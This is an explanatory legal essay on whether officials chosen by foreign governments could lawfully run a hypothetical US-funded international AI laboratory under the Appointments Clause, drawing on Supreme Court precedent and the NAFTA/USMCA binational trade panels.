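# The Appointments Clause and international officials directing a US AI project

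## Who counts as an officer of the United States, and why it matters for a shared AI project

The Appointments Clause of the US Constitution (Article II, section 2, clause 2) sets out who may appoint officers of the United States. The President appoints the most senior officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint the rest. Nobody else may appoint an officer. The rule causes little trouble for most federal jobs, but it becomes a problem when the United States shares an enterprise with other countries, because those countries will want a say in who runs it and the Clause does not allow foreign governments to appoint US officers.

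Suppose Congress pays for a federal AI laboratory on US soil and several other governments join it as members. An international council, with a seat for each member state, sets its policy. The member states elect a director-general to run it day to day, without nomination by the President or confirmation by the Senate. No such laboratory appears to exist as of December 2026.

The council and the director-general might hold three powers. The first is to hire, assign and discipline staff, who are mostly US government employees. The second is to control the facilities by deciding who gets computing time, who has access to the buildings and the models, and how the laboratory spends its money. The third, which is specific to an AI project, is to decide whether to start a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) and whether to release the finished model.

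Whether the member states may lawfully choose the people who hold these powers depends first on whether those people are officers of the United States. Only officers must be appointed in the way the Clause requires, but even if these people are not officers, other parts of the Constitution may prevent the member states from choosing them.

### The Clause and its purposes

Under the Clause, the President, "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate, shall appoint" ambassadors, Supreme Court justices and "all other Officers of the United States", but Congress "may by Law vest the Appointment of such inferior Officers" in the President alone, in the courts or in the heads of departments. These are the "exclusive means" of appointing an officer, in the Supreme Court's words, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026). A post's title and its place on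 an organisation chart do not affect whether its holder is an officer.

The drafters were reacting to a king who both created offices and filled them. John O. McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, traces the history in the Heritage Foundation's *The Appointments Clause*. After independence, several states gave their legislatures the power to appoint, and early drafts of the federal Constitution had the national legislature choose the judges. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts objected that a legislature was "too numerous, and too little personally responsible, to ensure a good choice". His alternative, nomination by the executive with the Senate's consent, failed on a tied vote in July 1787, but the Convention accepted it in September.

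The Appointments Clause stops any one branch from taking over appointments. Congress cannot fill executive posts itself, and the President cannot fill the senior ones without the Senate's consent. The Clause also lets the public know whom to blame for both "the making of a bad appointment and the rejection of a ...", as the Supreme Court put it in a passage the Congressional Research Service quotes.

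The worry about one branch taking power from another applies only loosely to an international project, since the President and Congress would presumably have agreed to the project together. The worry about blame applies much better. In Federalist No. 77, as McGinnis's essay for the Heritage Foundation recounts, Alexander Hamilton attacked New York's appointment council as "a conclave in which cabal and intrigue will have their full scope" and predicted "a scandalous bartering of votes and bargaining for places". Hamilton was writing about a state council, not foreign governments. Still, a director-general who wins the job through vote-trading among a dozen governments is close to what he feared, and American voters could punish only one of those governments.

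### A continuing position

The Supreme Court developed its test for who is an officer case by case, and combined the parts in *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018). An officer holds a continuing position established by law and exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws ...".

The requirement of a continuing position comes from *United States v. Germaine* (1879). The Commissioner of Pensions had appointed Germaine, a doctor in Maine, to examine people who drew or claimed federal pensions. Prosecutors charged him with extorting fees from them, using an 1825 statute that applied to officers of the United States. His lawyer argued that he was not an officer because neither the President, a court, nor a department head had appointed him. The Supreme Court agreed that he was not an officer, for two reasons. The Commissioner ran a bureau inside a department rather than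 the department itself, and the doctor's work did not amount to an office because his duties were "occasional and intermittent". He might carry out fifty examinations in a year or none, he earned two dollars for each, and he kept no place of business for the public. Justice Samuel Miller compared him to a man who supplies the pension agencies with fuel at a set price per ton.

At the time of the Supreme Court's *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), an importer who disputed a customs valuation could request a second one from a federal appraiser and an experienced merchant chosen by the customs collector. The importers argued that the merchant was an inferior officer and that the collector had no power to appoint him. The Court disagreed because he was an expert for a single case, whose position was "without tenure, duration, continuing emolument, or continuous duties". Yet the second valuation was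 conclusive, and the importer could not reopen it before a jury. A person may therefore take part in a final decision that costs a private party money without being an officer, if the job ends with the case.

A full-time director-general whose successor will inherit the same duties clearly holds a continuing position, even if the term is fixed. The council is a harder case because delegates who fly in twice a year look a little like Dr Germaine, but each seat continues after its holder leaves, and someone else fills it. In a 2022 decision described by the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court asked whether a temporary post was personal to one individual, whether it was fleeting, and whether its duties were more than incidental. The court concluded that court-appointed special prosecutors held a continuing position. Council seats would probably count as continuing positions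 too.

The Clause is less likely to cover an expert panel that the members assemble to judge one training run and then dissolve, though even this is uncertain. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court thought it "clear" that an independent counsel was an officer, although her job would end after a single investigation.

### Established by law

A post usually counts as established by law when a statute sets its duties, salary and method of appointment. Some courts have also accepted posts that exist only in agency regulations, if a statute authorised those regulations, but others have suggested that the statute must name or describe the post.

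If Congress wrote the director-general's post into the statute that funds the laboratory, the post would clearly meet this part of the test. But the member governments might instead create the post by agreement, without any act of Congress mentioning it. A defender of the project could then argue that the post is not a US office, so the director-general is not a US officer.

Judges have been wary of letting the government avoid the Clause by giving someone power without formally creating an office. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington said, in a passage the Congressional Research Service quotes, that it would seem "anomalous" for the Clause not to apply to people with significant authority merely because nobody had formally created their positions. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that the President "cannot create offices at his pleasure". In his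 view, a powerful post that no statute establishes is itself a constitutional violation. The Supreme Court has not settled the point. Litigation over Elon Musk's role in the Department of Government Efficiency raises it directly, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, has its own definitions of an office.

### Significant authority

Most of the argument about an international director would concern the third part of the test, which comes from a campaign finance case. When Congress created the Federal Election Commission, it let the President, the Speaker of the House and the President pro tempore of the Senate each appoint two of the six members. Senator James Buckley and others sued. According to *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Commission's summary of the 1976 decision, the Supreme Court let the Commission keep its informational and auditing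 work, which the justices regarded as legislative in nature. But members chosen this way could not make rules, enforce the law, bring civil suits, issue advisory opinions or decide who was eligible for public funds.

According to the Congressional Research Service, this was because each of these functions was "a significant governmental duty exercised pursuant to a public law". The Commission also carried them out without day-to-day supervision by the executive branch or Congress.

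*Lucia* concerned people with much less independence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had five administrative law judges, all chosen by its staff. One of them, Cameron Elliot, found that Raymond Lucia had misled investors about a retirement plan, fined him $300,000 and barred him from the investment industry for life. Lucia argued that Elliot was an officer who had not been properly appointed. The appeals court split five to five, and the Supreme Court sided with Lucia. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that the judges held career posts created by statute and had nearly all the tools of a federal trial judge: they took testimony, ruled on evidence and punished people who defied their orders. The SEC could review a judge's decision, but if it chose not to, the decision became the SEC's own.

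The SEC's judges were officers even though their decisions could be reviewed. Kagan thought their "last-word capacity" in unreviewed cases made their status an easier question than that of the US Tax Court's special trial judges in *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991). In major tax cases, a special trial judge only drafted an opinion, which had no force until a regular judge adopted it. The justices still held that special trial judges were officers, because of the discretion they used in running trials. An AI project would have a stronger defence if all its director's decisions needed a US official's signature to take effect than if they were merely open to review. But *Freytag* suggests that the signature might not be enough if the director held other important powers.

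Both sides in *Lucia* asked the justices to define "significant authority" more precisely, but the majority declined. Two separate opinions proposed different tests. Thomas, with Justice Neil Gorsuch, would count as an officer any federal civil official with an ongoing duty under a statute, including clerks and record-keepers. That test would cover an international director with almost any statutory role at a shared laboratory. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, with Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, would have required the power to make final decisions that bind the government or private parties, so a director who only made recommendations would not be an officer.

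Without a precise definition, the example project's three powers have to be compared with decided cases, and some comparisons are closer than others. On control of facilities, the Office of Legal Counsel has reasoned that building security, mail and maintenance involve no significant authority, but it concluded in 2007 that the power to sign contracts for the government does. The Congressional Research Service calls the contracting question unsettled in the courts. Deciding which researchers get computing time that Congress has paid for also looks rather like deciding who is eligible for public funds, one of the powers that the Federal Election Commission lost.

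Orders to staff and decisions about models resemble the precedents less closely. The officials in *Buckley* and *Lucia* regulated, sued or judged people outside the government. A director who tells a federal scientist to start a training run does none of that directly. But the scientist works under federal law and spends federal money, so it would be hard to argue that the order has nothing to do with "the laws of the United States". Much of the case for an international director would rest on a separate dispute over whether authority that originates in an agreement among governments comes from US law at all.

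### Principal and inferior officers

Officers are either principal or inferior. The President must nominate principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may instead let the President alone, a court or a department head appoint inferior officers. The distinction depends on whether the officer has a superior other than the President, not on the importance of the work, since both kinds exercise significant authority.

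The leading case is *Edmond v. United States* (1997), about military appeals judges. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the Supreme Court found that they were inferior officers although no single superior had complete control over them. One Senate-confirmed official set their rules of procedure and could remove them from judicial duty without giving a reason. He could not influence their rulings, but a higher court within the executive branch could review those rulings. The judges therefore could not make a final decision for the United States unless other executive officers permitted it.

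In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court applied the same rule and found a violation. Administrative patent judges could cancel patents, and no superior in the executive branch could review their decisions. The Court held that this power was incompatible with their appointment as inferior officers. It struck out the provision that blocked review, so that the Director of the Patent and Trademark Office could review the judges' decisions at his discretion, without having to review every one.

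*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) concerned the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of medical experts. The panel began as an advisory body whose members were ordinary employees. In 2010 Congress required private insurers to cover, free of charge, certain services that the panel recommended. The experts' work stayed much the same, but they became officers because their recommendations now bound insurers. The justices held that they were inferior officers because the Secretary of Health and Human Services could dismiss them at will and block a recommendation before it took effect. The Secretary did not need the power to require a particular recommendation.

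The 2010 change matters for decisions about AI models. If the laboratory's council published opinions on which models are safe to release, as advice to governments and companies, this would probably not make its members officers. If Congress then barred companies from selling any model the council had not cleared, the members would be in much the same position as the medical experts after 2010.

None of these three cases helps a project that hopes to avoid the Clause through review, because an officer whose work is reviewed by a superior is still an officer, though an inferior one. If the Secretary of Energy could reverse anything the director-general did and dismiss the director at will, the director would no longer need Senate confirmation. But the project would still need a statute letting the Secretary, or someone else the Clause allows, make the appointment. A vote of the member states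 would not be enough.

The member states need not be excluded from the selection process. The Congressional Research Service says it "might be constitutional" for outsiders to help vet and select candidates if the proper authority makes the final decision. Their role is presumably limited, since Chief Justice William Howard Taft warned in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that Congress may not set qualifications so narrow that it in effect picks the person itself. A foreign-approved list with only one name would invite the same objection.

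### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

The President controls officers through dismissal as well as appointment, and the law on dismissal changed sharply in 2026. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices business competition and consumer fraud, from dismissal except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Donald Trump fired two members in March 2025 without alleging any of these grounds, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued to get her post back. On 29 June 2026, six justices ruled for the President in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

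Chief Justice John Roberts argued from the structure of Article II that the President must be able to dismiss officers at will. The Constitution gives the executive power to the President alone, he reasoned, so officers who help with the work are using the President's power, and voters hold the President responsible for how they use it. Roberts found the same view in the First Congress, which in 1789 wrote the statutes for the first departments on the assumption that the President could already remove their heads. Sotomayor, in a dissent that two other justices joined, answered that the Constitution contains no provision on removal and that opinion at the founding was far more mixed.

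Although the case did not involve foreign officials, several of the sources and arguments Roberts used make an international council harder to defend. He quoted Charles Pinckney, a delegate to the 1787 Constitutional Convention, who said of the President, "Give him an able Council and it will thwart him". He also relied on Hamilton's warning against an executive "subject in whole or in part to the control and co-operation of others". Finally, he rejected the idea that long practice or the consent of the political branches can excuse a departure from the constitutional design, which weakens the reply that the President and Congress both agreed to the project.

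Before June 2026, a defender of the example project could cite the Federal Trade Commission as a case of Congress giving public power to people the President cannot fire. That comparison no longer works. It was never perfect, because a President had nominated the commissioners and the Senate had confirmed them. If the Constitution forbids protecting even those officials from dismissal, it is harder still to justify a director whom other governments chose and only they can dismiss. Roberts wrote that the other two branches cannot force on a President "those with whom he cannot work".

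A defender would point to the decision's limits. It covers people who exercise the President's power, and the Supreme Court declined to define the bounds of that power. Roberts noted that Congress has also chartered the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, and that nobody thinks they wield executive power. A laboratory that only does research somewhat resembles a university, but much less so if it is a federal agency with federal staff, as in the example. The justices also set the Federal Reserve apart because of its unusual history, which a new AI laboratory lacks, and upheld job protection for its governors the same day in *Trump v. Cook*.

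It is uncertain how far below the top of an agency the ruling reaches. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law scholar at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that its language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for civil service protections. If she is right, the President's control might extend to the laboratory's ordinary scientists, and an international director's orders to them would compete with his. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) is more cautious and treats it as an open question whether the President can remove inferior officers directly.

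Who can dismiss an officer also affects whether that officer is principal or inferior. In both *Edmond* and *Braidwood* the Supreme Court called removal at will a "powerful tool for control", and in both cases a US official held that power alongside some form of review. If only the member states could dismiss a director-general, the case for treating the director-general as an inferior officer would have to rest on review alone. The Court did not decide in *Braidwood* whether that is enough.

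## NAFTA and USMCA trade panels: foreign panelists whose rulings bind US agencies

Since 1989, panels that include foreign citizens have been able to overrule US agencies on US trade law. The agencies must follow the panels' rulings, even though the President does not nominate the panelists and the Senate does not confirm them. The panels are among the best precedents for the example project because Congress has ordered federal officials to obey people whom another government helped choose. Critics have called the arrangement unconstitutional from the start, but no court appears to have decided the question in more than thirty years of lawsuits.

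### How a panel replaces a court

An antidumping duty is an extra tariff on goods that a foreign firm sells in the United States for less than fair value. A countervailing duty offsets a subsidy from the exporter's government. In both kinds of case, the Commerce Department decides whether there was dumping or a subsidy, and the International Trade Commission (ITC) decides whether the imports have injured an American industry or threaten to. If both agencies answer yes, importers pay the duty.

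A company that objects can normally go to the US Court of International Trade, whose judges have life tenure, and then to a federal appeals court. Disputes over goods from Canada and Mexico can go to a panel instead. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994, either government in the dispute could request a five-person panel, and the request took the case away from the domestic courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NAFTA Binational Panel System* (1998). The US government could make the request only when a private party asked it to.

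*Chapter 19 of the NAFTA* (Applegate 1997) reprints the rules for choosing the five panelists. The member countries keep a roster of at least 75 candidates, all American, Canadian or Mexican citizens. Each government in the dispute appoints two panelists, normally from the roster, and may reject up to four of the other's choices. The two governments then agree on a fifth panelist or draw lots to decide which one chooses. Most panelists must be lawyers, and none may take instructions from a government.

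The US Trade Representative, who runs the country's trade negotiations, makes the selection for the United States. Candidates stay on the US list for a year and are paid only if they sit on a panel, according to the *Brief for Respondents* that the Department of Justice filed in 2006 to defend the system in court.

The panel does the job the court would have done. It applies the importing country's statutes, regulations and precedents, and defers to the agency as much as a domestic court would. It can uphold the agency's decision or send it back for action "not inconsistent with" the panel's ruling, but it never sets a duty itself. An Act of Congress requires the agency to comply, and the same panel then checks the new decision and can send it back again. No US court may review the outcome. A government, but not a company, can appeal to a committee of three current or former judges. To win,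 it must show that a fault such as serious bias or a plain excess of authority affected the decision and threatens the integrity of the panel system.

A dispute over Canadian softwood lumber shows how much power this gives a panel. In 2001 American producers asked for duties, Commerce found dumping and subsidies, and the ITC found a threat of injury. Canada asked for a panel to review the ITC's finding. The panel of three Americans and two Canadians sent the case back to the ITC several times, until the ITC concluded that the evidence did not support a threat of injury. The panel affirmed that revised finding in October 2004. The US government thought the panel had made legal errors and that one of the American panelists, a trade lawyer named Louis Mastriani, appeared to have a conflict of interest. It appealed to the committee of judges, which unanimously ruled against it in August 2005.

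The panel's decisions were also unanimous, so the Canadian panelists did not outvote anyone. But people without an Article II appointment had caused a federal agency to reverse its position on a question of US law, and the US government could not get the result changed.

### A stopgap that became permanent

The system began as a compromise in the US-Canada free trade agreement of 1988. Canadian officials believed that domestic politics influenced the American agencies, and they wanted the United States to change its trade law or else agree to common rules and a common tribunal. The United States refused both, so the two sides settled on panels that would apply existing US law. American negotiators resisted even those. According to the Canadian Bar Association's *Chapter 19 again*, Prime Minister Brian Mulroney liked to tell how Treasury Secretary James Baker slapped a memo accepting the panels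 on the table minutes before the negotiators' deadline.

The United States and Canada gave the panels up to seven years and meant to negotiate common rules on subsidies and unfair pricing in that time. Jean Anderson, the Commerce Department's chief counsel, told the Senate in 1988 that the panels were "simply an interim solution" and not a model for other agreements. She said they could work because the two countries' legal systems were so similar. By October 1993 the two countries had set up 48 panels and appeal committees, 30 of them to review American decisions. They never agreed on the common rules, and NAFTA's Chapter 19 made the system permanent and extended it to Mexico, whose law comes from a different tradition.

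When the three countries renegotiated NAFTA, the US Trade Representative wanted to change the panel system, but Canada insisted on keeping it and prevailed. Baker and Keiser (2019), in *NAFTA/USMCA Dispute Settlement Mechanisms and the Constitution*, found that Chapter 10 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) repeats the old text almost word for word, with a few additions about digital filing. A mechanism that its American sponsors presented as temporary has therefore lasted through three agreements. This gives anyone designing a shared AI project a reason to doubt that a provisional arrangement would stay provisional.

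Executive branch lawyers saw the constitutional problem before Congress approved the first version of the panel system. John McGinnis, whose later history of the Appointments Clause appears above, testified for the Justice Department in 1988. As Baker and Keiser recount, he accepted that a panel's ruling could bind the United States under international law, but not that it could bind a US agency under domestic law, because nobody had appointed the panelists in the way the Clause requires. He proposed that the President decide whether to order the agency to comply. The President would need real discretion to refuse, although the department expected him to approve nearly every ruling.

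Andreas Lowenfeld, a law professor who testified at the same hearing, said he was "astonished" at the idea that an agreement adopted by Congress was not law. Congress sided with him and made the rulings binding. It kept a version of the department's proposal only as a fallback.

### The argument of 1992

Four lawyers debated the question in the *Washington and Lee Law Review* in 1992. One of them, Alan Morrison of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, thought the panels plainly unlawful. The blog post *Is NAFTA Chapter 19 Constitutional?* reprints the core of his case. He argued that panels decide what US trade statutes mean, in rulings that have legal force and directly affect private companies as well as the government, and that only officers for whom the President and the Senate are accountable may do that. He thought it even worse that the panels could displace decisions by officials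 whom the President had nominated and the Senate had confirmed. He urged the courts to stop the practice "before it spreads to many other areas of law".

Jim Chen reached the same conclusion in *Appointments with disaster* (Chen, 2012), an article he reposted twenty years after it first appeared. In the abstract, he argued that the choice of panelists does not comply with the Clause and fits no exception that lets the government give its authority to people who are not officers. He cared most about the companies affected by the trade laws. They benefit from free trade like everyone else, he wrote, but should not have to give up the protection of accountable decision-makers in exchange. He also argued that the panels take work that belongs to the federal courts under Article III. That objection matters much less for an AI laboratory, which would not decide lawsuits.

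Morrison's argument depends heavily on the finality of the panels' rulings, but the merchant appraiser in *Auffmordt* shows that finality alone does not make someone an officer. To win, Morrison and Chen would also have to show that a panelist holds a continuing position, or that someone who reviews a federal agency should not have to hold one to count as an officer.

William Davey defended the panels, arguing that they satisfied even a strict reading of the Clause, that courts worry less about the separation of powers in foreign affairs, and that upholding the panels would support representative democracy because elected officials had agreed to them. The Congressional Research Service lists Harold Bruff's *Can Buckley Clear Customs?* (1992) among the analyses that favour the panels. It also reports that most of the constitutional scholars who examined the plan in 1988 thought it sound. They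 cited the panels' likeness to older international arbitration, the foreign affairs powers of Congress and the President, and the source of the panelists' authority. The Justice Department later developed these arguments at length in court and added that panelists serve only temporarily.

### Whether the rulings are really binding

Davey claimed that panel rulings are "in reality only advisory". The United States has promised to follow them, he reasoned, but a winning party could not get a panel or a US court to order the Commerce Department to comply. If the department refused, Canada might denounce the agreement, but nobody could force the United States to comply. On his reasoning, the panelists therefore did not exercise significant authority under US law.

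This is hard to reconcile with the statute. Congress wrote that the agencies "shall" take action not inconsistent with a panel's ruling, and the Justice Department told the court in 2006 that they "must". A ruling that agencies have a legal duty to follow is not advice, even if no court can enforce the duty. The lumber case also counts against Davey, since the ITC gave up a finding that it had repeatedly tried to support. Agencies do have some room, because a panel can reject their reasoning without dictating the result, and the blog post raises the possibility that they often reach a similar result by new reasoning. But an appeals court has similar power, and its rulings are not advisory.

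A second argument, as the Congressional Research Service summarises it, is that panelists apply US trade law only as part of an international agreement, so they do not act under "the laws of the United States" in the relevant sense. The NAFTA text that Applegate reprints supports this argument because it makes each country's trade statutes part of the agreement, solely for panel review.

The device works better for the panel's mandate, which does come from the agreement, than for the effects of the panel's rulings. The agency obeys because a US statute requires it to, and importers pay or stop paying a duty that another US statute imposes. An international AI director would face the same difficulty. The agreement among the member states might create the director's post, but American scientists would follow the director's orders because US law required them to.

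### Two centuries of arbitration

In 2006, the Justice Department argued mainly from history. Under the Jay Treaty of 1794, the United States and Britain set up commissions to settle claims by each other's citizens. The King appointed two members of each commission, the President appointed two, and those four chose a fifth by agreement or by drawing lots. The commissions' decisions were final. The commission that heard American shipping claims issued 565 awards, 553 of them to Americans.

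Opponents of the treaty raised the Appointments Clause at the time, and Alexander Hamilton answered them in January 1796. He wrote that the commissioners were "not in a strict sense OFFICERS" but "arbitrators between the two countries", and that the government had often chosen special agents for special purposes in other ways. Because George Washington backed the treaty and the Senate approved it, the episode is good evidence of how the founding generation read the Clause, though slightly weaker evidence than the department suggested. The treaty required the Senate's consent to the President's two choices, so the episode supports letting foreign appointees and a jointly chosen fifth member vote, but does little to justify how the United States selects its own panelists.

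Many similar bodies followed. An 1839 convention with Mexico made the King of Prussia or his representative the tie-breaker. An 1871 treaty with Britain let an international commission re-examine wartime ship seizures, including some the Supreme Court had already ruled on. The department cited a count of at least 249 instances between 1794 and the Second World War in which international tribunals decided private claims, many involving the United States. The Iran-US Claims Tribunal, created in 1981, is a more recent example. The department found no court decision holding such an agreement unconstitutional.

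McGinnis had called this history "misplaced" when he spoke for the same department in 1988. He argued that a claims commission's ruling against the United States created an obligation to another country but left domestic law unchanged. A trade panel, by contrast, reviews a US agency's action under a US statute and can require the agency to act again.

The department's closest counterexample in 2006 was a 1935 convention with Canada about damage a Canadian smelter caused in the United States. The convention's tribunal applied US law alongside international law, but it decided how Canada should make amends for pollution and did not supervise an American regulator. The older cases show convincingly that foreign appointees may decide claims between countries, but they offer much weaker support for letting foreign appointees tell a federal agency how to do its job. Roberts's opinion in *Slaughter*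 further weakens the argument from long practice, although he was writing about dismissal, not treaties.

Between 1988 and 2006 the Justice Department had also changed its position on arbitration in general. William Barr, then the head of its Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), told Congress in 1989 and 1990 that the Clause barred the government from binding arbitration unless the arbitrators were properly appointed. OLC took the opposite view in *Constitutional Limitations on Federal Government Participation in Binding Arbitration* (1995). It reasoned that an officer must hold a position of employment within the federal government, and that an arbitrator whom the parties hire for one dispute is more like an independent contractor.

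OLC added that its reasoning should also cover members of international bodies "who are not appointed to represent the United States". The Canadian panelists fit that description, and the American ones probably do too, because they are barred from taking instructions from their government. A US delegate on an AI laboratory's council would not fit it.

OLC's position may not be secure. The Supreme Court has since become much more formalist about appointments, which led Calabrese (2023), in *Deciding Without an Appointment*, to reconsider whether federal agencies may use binding arbitration.

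### Temporary service

The panels' best defence is that a panelist has no duties until a case arrives, works on that case alone and then leaves. In 1898 Attorney General John Griggs used this reasoning to conclude that a commissioner who was to settle claims over British ships seized in the Bering Sea held no office, because his work would end with a limited list of claims. Under a second opinion, in 1900, people on a standing list of arbitrators much like the NAFTA roster were not officers either. Even though they might stay on the list for six years, they "may never actually exercise any functions at all".

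*Auffmordt* is an even closer precedent, because the merchant appraiser and the trade panelist are both outside experts brought in for a single customs dispute. A judge who wanted to uphold the panels could rely almost entirely on *Auffmordt*.

The comparison with the merchant appraiser is open to two objections. First, the appraiser estimated the value of some goods alongside a permanent federal appraiser, whereas a trade panel interprets statutes, reviews the reasoning of two agencies and has no federal official among its members. The second and more serious objection is that the panel's function continues even though its members change. The department's own brief quoted Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote in 1823 that it is hard to tell an employment from an office if the duties "continue though the person be changed". In the brief, the department also accepted much the same test for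 temporary posts that a federal appeals court applied to special prosecutors in 2022. A critic could argue that the panel system passes that test even if a single panel does not.

The department answers that no particular seat lasts, because each panel exists for only one case and the next one has different members and a different mandate. That seems right under the older decisions, although *Morrison v. Olson* leaves some doubt.

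In a shared AI project, this defence could cover experts whom the member states assemble for a single dispute, but not a full-time director-general.

### Foreign affairs

The department's last main argument was that courts give the President and Congress more freedom when the two act together in foreign affairs. It relied on *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld the settlement with Iran that sent Americans' claims to an international tribunal. It also pointed out that Canada was the United States' largest trading partner and that the panels were a "bargained-for element" of a trade agreement.

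Baker and Keiser reply by quoting Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in a 2014 case on presidential appointments that the separation of powers protects individual liberty, so its force "does not depend on whether the encroached-upon branch approves the encroachment". On this view, the agreement of both branches does not settle whether the panels are constitutional. The text of the Clause also counts against the defenders. The first officials it lists are ambassadors, other public ministers and consuls, so the drafters evidently did not think that foreign affairs should be exempt.

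Deference probably helps most with a close question, which is how Davey presented it. It could lead a court to treat trade panelists as arbitrators when the precedents support either view. It seems less likely to lead a court to uphold a post that otherwise meets every part of the definition of an officer.

### What later decisions add

*Arthrex* did not change the test for who is an officer, so it is still possible to argue that panelists are not officers because their service is temporary. But if that argument fails, the panels are now harder to defend. Before the 2021 decision, a defender could have said that the American panelists were inferior officers at most. Congress could then have let a department head appoint them, and the US Trade Representative's role might have come close to satisfying the Clause. After *Arthrex*, it is very hard to argue that they are inferior officers, because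 no superior in the executive branch can review a panel's ruling. If the panelists are officers at all, they are probably principal officers who need the Senate's consent. Canada's and Mexico's appointments would violate the Clause whether their panelists were principal or inferior officers.

Dismissal creates a similar problem. Garman and Bell (2011), in *The North American Free Trade Agreement*, compared the panels with the accounting board in *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), whose members had two layers of protection from dismissal. The Supreme Court struck down that arrangement because it left the President too little control. The President has even less control over a panelist. Under the NAFTA text, a government can remove a panelist it accuses of breaking the code of conduct only if the other government agrees. *Slaughter* makes the comparison more damaging, but again only if the panelists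 exercise the President's power.

### Lawsuits that never reached the question

Congress expected a constitutional challenge and wrote special rules for one. Only a party that took part in a panel proceeding may sue, and it must do so in the federal appeals court in Washington within thirty days after official notice that the panel's review is complete. Any appeal to the Supreme Court must follow within ten days. Garman and Bell note that a challenger who loses may have to pay the other side's legal costs.

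The first suit, in 1992, failed because the plaintiffs filed it in the wrong court. In 1994, after a panel had twice sent back a decision on Canadian timber, a group of American lumber producers sued in the proper court. They withdrew the case in January 1995, once the US and Canadian governments had begun to negotiate.

In *American Coalition for Competitive Trade v. Clinton* (1997), an appeals court dismissed a challenge to the panel system without deciding whether the panels were constitutional. The plaintiff, an association of companies and other organisations that had never taken part in a panel case, alleged that NAFTA had cost its members jobs. The court dismissed the suit because the association could not connect any particular injury to a panel or to the panel system. The judges also upheld the requirement that a challenger first go through a panel proceeding, which they found typical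 of administrative law. They said that a statute barring every constitutional claim would raise "serious due process concerns", but thought this one left a reasonable route open for somebody with a concrete stake.

The lumber producers fit that description. In September 2005, a month after the government lost its appeal to the committee of judges, they returned to the same court with *Coalition for Fair Lumber Imports v. United States*. Their complaint, summarised in the blog post *NAFTA Chapter 19 and the Constitution*, accused Congress of outsourcing judicial power and relied on the Appointments Clause, among other provisions. The Justice Department filed its long defence in March 2006. The two governments then settled the lumber dispute. On 12 December 2006 the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, as Harvard Law School's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Challenge to NAFTA* reported.

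Baker and Keiser, writing thirteen years later, knew of no challenge that had ended in a decision on the merits. The panels have survived largely because few people can sue and because governments settle the disputes in which someone does. Their survival is therefore only limited evidence that they are constitutional, and a court that took up the question now would not have to overrule any earlier decision.

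### The President's advance acceptance

Even a successful challenger might gain nothing, because Congress adopted a fallback from the Justice Department's proposal. If a court holds that panel rulings cannot bind the agencies, the President may "accept, as a whole" a panel ruling that sends a decision back to the agency. The agency must then comply, and no court may review the President's or the agency's action.

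If the President read each ruling and decided whether to accept it, this would be adoption in the full sense, because the panel would only recommend and an elected official would give the recommendation its legal force. The department defended the fallback on these grounds in 2006. It compared the arrangement to the statute the Supreme Court considered in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), under which the President had to accept or reject a commission's whole list of military bases to close. It also warned that a rule against such arrangements could threaten the President's power to carry out United Nations Security Council decisions.

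But in an order published in January 1989, Ronald Reagan accepted all future panel rulings in case the fallback ever took effect, and Bill Clinton did the same for NAFTA in 1993. Under these orders, a ruling would bind the agency without any US official considering it first. The department told the court that nothing in the Constitution or the statute prevents a President from accepting rulings in advance.

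That is the weakest part of its defence, because a President who signs such an order approves decisions that do not yet exist, by people not yet chosen. If one signature could satisfy the Clause for every later ruling, the requirement would mean very little. In the order's favour, the President can presumably revoke it at any time, and voters know who signed it. The review that *Arthrex* required was also discretionary, but it was available in every case, and the patent judges were already officers appointed by a department head. A standing order is closer to review than to adoption, since the foreign-appointed body's decision takes effect unless the President acts to stop it.

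An AI agreement could avoid the difficulty by making McGinnis's version the main rule. The laboratory's council would recommend each training run, and a US officer with real freedom to refuse would sign or decline. The other governments might object that this gives the United States a veto. Canada had a milder form of the same concern when it sought the trade panels, because it did not trust US officials to judge its exports fairly.

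### The present objection

In *USMCA Chapter 10 Binational Panel Review Should Be Eliminated*, the U.S. Lumber Coalition, which represents American producers, still argues that panelists issue binding decisions about US law without an appointment that satisfies the Clause. The coalition also argues that the panels are no longer needed. They were meant to fill a gap until the countries agreed on detailed rules for duties, and the coalition says the World Trade Organization agreements later supplied those rules. It also blames the panels for years-long delays that have tied up billions of dollars in duties.

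The coalition represents an industry that has lost important cases before panels, so readers have reason to treat its account of the panels' quality with some caution. Its constitutional argument does not depend on that account and is essentially the one Morrison made in 1992.

The USMCA let opponents of the panels pursue their goal through politics as well as the courts. It scheduled a joint review by the three governments for July 2026, six years after it took effect. Each government could then recommend changes and say whether it wanted to extend the agreement beyond 2036. If the governments agreed to end Chapter 10, in that review or later, the lumber producers would get what they want, but this would also remove the most likely occasion for a court to decide whether foreign appointees may give binding instructions to a US agency.

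## WTO and World Court rulings: decisions that need a US official to act

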